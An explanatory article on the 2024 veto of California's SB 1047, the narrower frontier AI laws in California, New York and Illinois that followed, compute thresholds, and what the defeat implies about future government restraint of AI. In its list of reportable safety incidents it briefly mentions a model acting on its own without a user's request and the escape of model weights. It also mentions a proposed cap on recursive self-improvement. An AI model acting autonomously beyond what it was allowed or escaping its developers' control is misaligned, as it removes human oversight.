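# The veto of California's SB 1047 and other defeated frontier AI bills as evidence of whether governments will restrain AI

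## The bills, the offices that decide on them, and degrees of restraint

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. People who argue about AI policy have since cited the veto as a sign of how governments choose between restraining AI and leaving it alone. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. California, New York and Illinois then enacted laws narrower than SB 1047, which mostly require developers to publish and report information about their models. By November 2026, Newsom was recommending some of the vetoed bill's measures and others that went further.

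### Frontier models and the compute threshold

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers using a body of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. This description makes a poor legal test, because a developer needs to know in advance whether a statute applies, and nobody can judge how capable a model is until it exists.

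Legislators have therefore mostly relied on a quantity they can count, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law applies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), and California's bills used the same figure. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

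Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for basing thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and a company that rents out the computers can check it without learning trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

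Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that compute is a crude measure of danger, because some enormous models are harmless, some small ones are not, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. They recommend using the threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and then testing those models to decide what the developer must do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the models the Chinese company DeepSeek was then offering fell below the 10^26 threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

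In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations on the H100, then Nvidia's newest AI chip. He assumed that each chip in a well-run training job performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, the run takes about 35 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 10,000 chips. It costs $69 million at $2 per chip-hour, and Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. These are March 2024 prices, and the cost of reaching 10^26 operations falls as chips improve.

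Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in the group's data to cross the threshold was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

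So when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, there was probably no public model above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number at two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its slow and fast cases. A fixed threshold covers more models every year even if the law is never amended, so a statute that looks narrow when signed may not stay narrow. Researchers who want a stable category define it relatively. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models.

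There is also some dispute about which compute to count. California's 2025 law includes the compute developers spend on fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In 2024 fine-tuning usually made up around 1 per cent of the total, so including it hardly changed the sum. But they also report that improvements after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would. If that is right, developers can add a good deal of capability while adding almost nothing to the compute the law counts.

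### From bill to law, and what can stop it

Nearly all US state legislatures have two houses. A member introduces a bill in one of them ("SB" stands for Senate Bill, "AB" for Assembly Bill). Committees examine it, often rewrite it and sometimes decline to advance it. If the full house passes it, the other house goes through the same steps, and if that house changes the text, the first must vote again. Once both houses have passed the same text, the bill goes to the governor.

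A governor can sign a bill into law or veto it, normally returning it with a written explanation. The legislature can override a veto, which in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a further option in New York, "chapter amendments", which let the governor negotiate substantial changes with the legislature as a condition of signing. A count of vetoes would miss any New York bill altered this way.

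The Illinois law passed easily. The Illinois House approved it unanimously on 27 May 2026, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it. The legislature formally sent him the bill on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). He signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit duty begins a year later.

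Governors can also issue executive orders, which direct the agencies under them but do not create new duties for private companies. Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. It directed an agency to report on whether California should require a "kill switch" for frontier models and place auditors inside the laboratories. The legislature would have to pass a bill to require either.

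Federal law can displace US state law, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a whole subject. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 sought the same result for AI. The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), a hostile account, called the order a threat to laws that protect children and the elderly. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot void a state law by itself, and its effect depends on what courts and Congress do afterwards.

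In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to reject an attempt to preempt US state AI laws through Congress. The proposal's name, "AI moratorium," has caused confusion, because it applied to laws and would not have paused the development of AI. The House of Representatives had approved a ten-year version. The first Senate version, as Inside Privacy recounts, was labeled a "temporary pause" and made certain federal broadband money conditional on a state's compliance. The proposal's defeat kept state regulation possible, so the vote was not a refusal to slow AI down.

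### A scale of restraint

"Regulating AI" covers duties that differ widely in how much control they take from developers. The scale below lists them from lightest to heaviest.

1. Disclosure: the developer must publish something about its models or its precautions. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, an account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.
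2. Incident reporting: the developer must tell the authorities when something goes wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
3. Outside audit: someone independent must check the developer's conduct. The Illinois law requires an audit every year, which no earlier US state law of this kind did, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out.
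4. Liability: the developer pays if its model does harm. New York's RAISE Act, in the form that reached the governor, tied liability to harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that the developer could reasonably have prevented.
5. Shutdown requirement: the developer must be able to switch the model off. SB 1047 would have demanded this before training began.
6. Blocking power: a public authority can stop the release or use of a model. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
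7. A cap or ban on development: the law limits what anyone may build. The same announcement recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The last two examples are recommendations and bind nobody yet.

The ranking is based on who decides whether a model goes ahead. Under a disclosure law, the developer decides and the public can read about the decision. Under a liability law, the developer still decides but has to pay more for a bad decision. With blocking power, an official can overrule the developer. The ranking doesn't measure how well each measure works, since large enough damages might deter more recklessness than a blocking power that no official dares to use.

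Government restraint, in the strict sense of a binding public limit on developing or releasing a model, belongs to the upper part of this scale. A shutdown requirement qualifies when it is a condition of training, as in SB 1047, because a developer who could not meet it could not lawfully start. Disclosure, incident reporting and audit do not qualify, however useful they are. The version of the RAISE Act that reached the governor is harder to place. It prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the developer would have made the first judgement about what was unreasonable. A bad judgement would have risked penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill therefore falls somewhere between liability and blocking power.

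Every duty on the scale can carry a penalty, but a fine for failing to publish a document differs from liability for harm. SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation, about 1 per cent of Clark's estimate of the cost of a single training run at the threshold.

There is a reasonable argument that weaker restraints lead to stronger ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave the public exposed. Disclosure and incident reports produce evidence about risk that later laws can draw on. On this view, a transparency law is a first step towards stricter ones. Whether those follow depends on politics and cannot be determined from the text of the first law.

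### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium on US state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against US state AI laws |
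| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, with changes agreed with the legislature |
| 2026 | Members of Congress draft bills that pair federal oversight of AI with limits on US state law |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor Pritzker of Illinois signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26 |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom announces the recommendations that followed from the order |

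## The argument from defeated bills to government inaction

People who doubt that governments will ever restrain AI often point to the veto of SB 1047. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. SB 1047 required little of developers.
2. It had wide support among voters, scientists and legislators.
3. It failed anyway.
4. Stopping the release of a profitable model is a far heavier demand than anything in SB 1047.
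5. So governments will not stop such a release, even when the danger is visible.

The most important part of the pessimist's claim is that governments would refuse to restrain AI even once the danger was plain. Governments already neglect many dangers that nobody can see yet, so one more example would surprise few people.

### Writers who draw the inference, and writers who reject it

Leicht's *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* comes close to the full argument. Leicht expected politicians abroad to reason that if California would not pass even "a purportedly minimal bill", the case for such laws could not be strong. Leicht also expected later fights to be harder, because the bill's opponents were still organizing in 2024 and would be ready next time. And since most leading developers are in California, a foreign government that wanted to interrupt an illegal training run would often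 need California's help. Leicht was mostly predicting how others would read the veto, and did not say that governments will never act.

Other writers attribute the defeat to the industry's power. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames a pressure campaign by technology companies. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* singles out Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in three AI companies, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, told KQED that amendments had left the bill mostly symbolic, and that Silicon Valley would learn from the veto that "probably nobody's going to make them fix it". If companies can defeat a symbolic bill, they can presumably also defeat one that would cost them a lot of money. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that AI companies will probably gain political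 and economic power and lobby against restraint as they now lobby against regulation. If so, restraint will get harder the longer governments wait.

An older version of the argument, in Nate Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), uses the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious. Few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it. Yet governments did not agree to ban it even after a pandemic that killed millions and that some people suspect began in a laboratory. Soares concluded that they would not coordinate on AI either, where far more money is at stake and the case for expecting catastrophe is harder to follow. In one respect this is better evidence than the veto, because the harm had already happened. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Soares's later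 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the example, with the caveat in a note that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding such research.

Some opponents of SB 1047 also saw the veto as a turning point, and welcomed it. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047* called the veto "a hopeful sign of a changing culture".

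Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, rejected the argument that its veto predicts government inaction in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*: "So one specific governor vetoed one specific bill. So what?" He expected a law the next year or soon after. Several opponents of the bill also expected more regulation. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* makes the forecast in its title. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* warned against treating the decision as "a free pass for the AI industry". Dean Ball, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, approved of the veto but pointed out that, by Newsom's own count, the governor had signed 17 other AI bills that session.

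Predictions that legislation would stall were wrong. *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that "There might not be another try" and that nobody would copy the bill, but California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws since. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House also counts against Leicht's prediction of harder fights. But the pessimists may still be right that governments will not restrain AI. SB 53 passed in a weakened form after industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, and none of the three laws lets an official block a model.

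### Testing the premises

Commentators disagree about how much SB 1047 required. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of its demands as having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, note that ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill would largely have clarified this duty. Ball calls it "a sweeping bill" and lists liability, customer identity checks at data centers, a new auditing industry with its own regulator, and whistleblower protections, most of which hardly anyone debated. The shutdown requirement alone made SB 1047 more demanding than any law the three states have passed since.

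Alexander used share prices to test how much investors expected the bill to hurt AI companies. On the first trading day after the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance, so the veto should have restored about a third of any value that investors thought the bill would destroy. If they had feared a 9% loss, the shares should have risen by a noticeable 3%. A feared loss of 1% would have produced a rise of a third of a per cent, too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. The test therefore rules out a large burden on these four companies, but not a small one. It still favors the first premise, though it gives little information about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares.

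*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' press release, which lists supporters of SB 1047 including more than 70 academics, over 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions and 77% of California voters. A poll that Ball helped to word found 62% in favor and 25% against. Mowshowitz cites that poll but grants that most voters had not thought much about the subject.

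That concession matters because of the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarizes his view that industry can be expected to capture regulation. A few large companies each have a great deal at stake and make sure officials know it, while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of people with other concerns. If Stigler is right, it is normal for a popular bill to lose to a determined industry. The second and third premises together are then weaker evidence than they seem that governments won't act, and a disaster that made voters care as much as the companies do could change the result.

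Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047, and one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, stopped it with a veto. Mowshowitz listed several reasons why Newsom might decide differently another time. An AI incident might change the politics, or his advisers might change their minds. The veto might also have been due to something specific to this bill, such as powerful people wanting to deny its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a victory.

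SB 1047's drafting probably hurt it too. Kohler and Klaus think the bill attracted so much criticism partly because its first version included penalties for perjury and unfamiliar legal language that could have had large effects on openly released models. Legislators amended the bill heavily, but it already had opponents by then.

Someone may also oppose a California law but favor a federal one. Opponents argued that the bill intruded on national security, a federal responsibility, and *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in a computing journal, considers which level of government should act. This objection explains some of the opposition but not much of the veto, since Newsom conceded in his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprints, that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The pessimist's conclusion is about governments in general, but the European Union adopted binding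 rules for general-purpose models in the same year.

The veto also came early. Probably no public model had yet crossed the compute threshold, and reformers usually lose a few times before they succeed. One reply to Soares's post said significant legislation normally takes six to ten years, and cited the eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, the power to negotiate drug prices. Legislators had introduced SB 1047 less than eight months before the veto.

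**Does refusing a small demand predict refusing a large one?** The fourth premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if circumstances stay the same. The premise itself describes different circumstances, in which officials are looking at a dangerous model. In 2020, governments that had neglected cheap preparations for a pandemic took the much larger step of closing schools and businesses because people had started dying.

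*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments tend to react to events, so AI pauses and limits on deployment that look hopeless now may become open to discussion after an incident. People replying to Soares cited precedents including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of the Year 2000 computer bug and the US program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AI is harder than any of those.

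*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers which incidents would prompt an adequate response. People would have to notice the event, blame AI for it, and turn against further development, and a worked-out policy would have to be ready. A pandemic engineered with an AI model's help might fail to meet most of these conditions. Investigators might never establish the model's role, and companies could argue that the world now needed better AI to design vaccines. The post concludes that quite possibly no warning will produce an adequate response.

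*Warning Shots a Theory* replies that past disasters are the wrong comparison because most did not threaten politicians personally, and AI might. The post's best precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But this example undermines the post's argument as much as it supports it, because governments that understood the weapons' power went on to build tens of thousands of them.

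The word "visible" is also open to interpretation. A reader's reply to Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and like an easily patched bug to another. Whenever a government refuses to act, a pessimist can therefore say it did so in the face of danger and an optimist can say the danger was not yet clear, so neither can be proved wrong. Testing the claim requires defining "visible" in advance, for example as an official inquiry that attributes deaths to a model.

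A record of passed and defeated bills leaves out those that legislators never introduced. Legislators who expect a veto may not draft a strong bill, or may draft a mild one that passes easily. A long list of passed bills could then hide a great deal of industry power. Stigler's theory, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* presents it, includes power over the agenda, which would produce this kind of gap. But legislators also leave bills unwritten when a danger seems remote, and they might write them quickly if it came closer. The missing bills therefore make the record less informative without favoring either side.

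### How far one veto should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine these points. The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate the method. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that governments will not act even when danger is visible. Suppose also that the veto had a probability of 0.8 if that is true and 0.6 if it is false. The revised estimate is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 57%.

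The veto moves the estimate by seven points. It is weak evidence because it was likely under both views, with a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.6 under the other. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between those probabilities, not on how much the defeat hurt the bill's supporters.

| Event | Probability if governments will not act | Probability if they will | Estimate moves from 50% to |
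|---|---|---|---|
| A veto, as above | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| A veto equally likely either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| A veto that a willing government would probably have avoided | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Refusal to stop a model after an official inquiry has tied it to deaths | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Signature of a mild transparency law | 0.7 | 0.8 | 47% |

Most of the disagreement about SB 1047 is over the third column, the probability that a government willing to act later would still have vetoed the bill. Someone who thinks the bill was popular and imposed little burden will believe that such a government would probably have signed it, and will pick something like 0.3. Drafting problems, timing and inattentive voters all raise the figure, because they are reasons even a government that would act in an emergency might have vetoed this bill in 2024. A figure of 0.6 or higher seems more reasonable,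 since no model had yet caused the harm the bill aimed to prevent.

Further defeats would raise the estimate slowly. Three independent vetoes, each with the probabilities in the first row, would take it from 50% to about 70%. Three real defeats would raise it less if the same companies opposed the bills in the same political climate, because the defeats would not be independent. The effect also depends on the starting estimate. With the first-row probabilities, a single veto would raise an estimate of 20% only to 25%, and an estimate of 80% to 84%.

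### What each kind of evidence can establish

The text of a bill or statute is the best evidence of what it would require developers to do, and therefore of whether a defeated bill was mild. The version matters because much of the criticism of SB 1047 concerned language that later amendments changed. The text alone does not show whether officials would have enforced the bill.

A recorded vote shows whether a legislator was willing to support one version of a bill on a given day, but not how much the legislator cared about it. Some legislators may vote for a popular bill because they expect the governor to veto it, which is one reason to be careful about treating a bill's passage as proof that the legislature would pass a stronger one.

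Stated reasons are weak evidence of motive. Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill covered only the largest models, and neither Alexander nor Mowshowitz believed him. Leicht thought dismissing the reasons completely was an overcorrection, because politicians at least choose arguments that seem safe to make. Stated reasons also create a standard for judging later behavior. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The same message called for rules based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes that demand as a ground for postponing transparency laws, but rejecting a bill for lack of evidence does at least imply that evidence could change the decision.

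Lobbying records can show who paid, who met the governor's staff and what they wanted, but they rarely prove that the money decided the outcome. According to KQED, industry insiders lobbied Newsom's office on both sides of SB 1047. Mowshowitz could not tell whether Newsom had given in to the industry, was sincerely worried about innovation or was thinking about running for president, and a list of payments would be consistent with all three. The records are better evidence about the companies that lobbied. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, used the lobbying this way, though his reading was harsh. He took it to mean that the companies want to be "accountable to no one".

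In a poll, 62% of respondents favored SB 1047. A supporter and a critic of the bill worded the question together, so bias in the wording is not a major concern. But favoring the bill in a poll doesn't mean any of them would vote against a governor over it, and governors care more about votes than about poll answers.

Later conduct is the best test of the pessimist's claim, because it can show what the same officials do when the danger looks different. Alexander was sure in 2024 that Newsom had no plan for anything stricter. In September 2026, after a series of AI incidents, Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). This is some evidence against the view that visible danger makes no difference to governments, though his order only asked for advice, which is much easier than stopping a release.

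## What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is about 25 pages long, and most of it concerns plans, records and reports. One short paragraph goes much further and forbids a developer to release a covered model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition counts against the premise of the pessimist's argument, that the bill required little of developers.

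### Covered models and critical harms

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to estimate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company could not have avoided the bill by owning cheap chips.

At Clark's March 2024 price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for 1.44 × 10^26 operations. The cost test was therefore already harder to meet than the compute test, and cheaper computing would have widened the gap. At half the price, a model would have needed 2.88 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost test. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing California department, was to revise the compute threshold every year. But it could not change the dollar figures, according to the *SB 1047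 Section-By-Section Summary*, and these rose only with inflation. At Clark's price, lowering the compute threshold would have brought in no extra models, because the cost test would still have excluded them.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The original developer stayed responsible for copies of its model and many modified versions, which the bill called derivatives. Oddly, the bill, read literally, counted a copy fine-tuned below the compute threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That leaves out the cheap fine-tuning that can strip a model of its safeguards. The *Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version, and the drafters presumably meant that.

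Critical harm covered four kinds of event that a model caused or "materially enabled":

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, resulting in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions, causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime for a human (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
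- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's activities had not caused or materially enabled. The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that, in practice, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model.

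### Duties before training

SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect a covered model against theft and tampering, including by well-resourced attackers, before starting to train it. The developer would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. The developer would have decided when to carry out a shutdown, but it would have had to describe those circumstances in advance and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

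The main document SB 1047 would have required was a written safety and security protocol. Developers would have had to explain how they would keep the risk of critical harm from becoming unreasonable, how they would test for that risk, and how the tests accounted for later changes to the model. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Developers would also have had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge, review it every year and publish it. They could redact the published version to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, but the attorney general could demand the full version.

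The bill let the company decide most of what went into its protocol. It did not require specific tests or set a score that a model had to reach.

### Duties at release and afterwards

Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model.

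These duties, and the ban on models posing an unreasonable risk, would have applied to internal use as well as release. The only exceptions would have been training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A company could not, for example, have used a dangerous model to write its own code, even if it never released the model.

From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, the first due within 30 days after the model's release. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the failure of critical controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event would have counted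 only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which would have excluded much ordinary misbehavior.

SB 1047 would have let employees take concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and barred developers from silencing them or retaliating against them. The protection would have covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It would also have applied to warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill, and about risks that involved no violation of the law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

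The bill would also have imposed duties on companies renting out large computing clusters. These duties applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, a rate at which a run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and payment method and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut off the resources the customer was using, which could have mattered if a developer lost control of its own shutdown switch.

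A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. The governor would appoint five members, subject to state Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would choose the other four. The governor's appointees had to include someone from the AI industry, someone from the open-source community, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The board would approve the Government Operations Agency's compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. It would have no power to license models or order them off the market.

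### Reasonable care and enforcement

Much of the bill depended on "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. This is the standard in ordinary negligence law. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers already.

A court deciding a negligence case looks at earlier decisions and expert opinion. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts treat a breach of a safety statute or of industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness. Compliance with regulations helps a defendant but does not normally settle the case. The harm must also have been foreseeable, and AI companies' public warnings about misuse would make it hard for them to argue that it was not.

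Under SB 1047, the judge would also have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with competitors would have put pressure on the most careless company, but if every developer had tested badly, each could have cited the others' poor testing in its defense. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the related problem that many of the leading experts a court might call have close ties to the companies.

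Negligence law has larger weaknesses for catastrophes. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a loss many times that size. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage companies from investigating risks, because their findings may later become evidence against them. SB 1047 would have addressed this second problem fairly well by requiring developers to test and keep records, and by counting a rigorous investigation in their favor.

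The bill would also have let the attorney general act before anyone was hurt, by suing over a violation and asking a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Some press coverage understated this power. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but could request a halt to a dangerous operation. Tech Policy Press came closer to the final text when it described a cut in the power to seek civil penalties.

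Under SB 1047, a court could generally fine a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A developer that merely failed to publish its protocol would probably have been ordered to publish it but not fined. If a violation caused real harm, the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which could have been far larger than the fines. Some breaches of the whistleblower rules carried a separate fine under labor law, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

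### The bill as introduced and the bill as passed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a harsher bill on 7 February 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A developer that could make the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to take a long list of precautions.

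| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance; no cost test | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Starting to train | Forbidden for an uncertified model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed once security, shutdown capability and protocol were in place |
| Release | Forbidden for an uncertified model while an unreasonable risk remained | Forbidden for any covered model posing an unreasonable risk |
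| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Public body | Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Board of Frontier Models, overseeing an existing agency |
| False certification | Perjury | No new crime |
| Fines | No condition of harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat, except for some whistleblower violations |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion of the model named as remedies | Injunctions and other appropriate relief |

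Legislators made these changes in several rounds. In June they narrowed the bill to very large models and addressed open-source developers' worries about shutdown, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed to strengthen the bill by removing an exemption from most duties and requiring outside audits from 2028. The final bill moved the start of the audits up to 2026.

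The August amendments, which Anthropic among others had pressed for, mostly scaled the bill back. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued guidance, reviewed developers' certificates and charged them fees. Three of its tasks went to the Government Operations Agency: updating the compute threshold, writing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Wiener also removed the perjury penalty, limited most fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. In exchange, the bill now required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier version had required them to give only to the Division.

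A subtler amendment changed the legal standard. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from causing critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause it. This shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. The difference is large because developers cannot guarantee how their models will behave, so a company could take every sensible precaution and still be unable to give that assurance.

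Deleting the words "shutdown" and "deletion" from the list of remedies probably changed less. A court could still grant an injunction or any other relief it thought appropriate. Under the February version, a court could order a model's deletion only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text applied that condition to most fines but not to injunctions.

### A covered model with inconclusive tests

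Suppose a company trains a covered model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a market cost of about $140 million. It tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Novices using the model do better than novices using a search engine at some steps and no better at others. The company's biologists disagree about whether the difference matters.

The company would not have had to delete the model and could have kept testing it indefinitely. If its own protocol barred release until tests showed that the model could not contribute seriously to a weapon, the company would have had to withhold it, because the bill required developers to implement their protocols as written. A developer that promised less in its protocol would have had more freedom to release its model, although a court could later have counted the weak promise against it.

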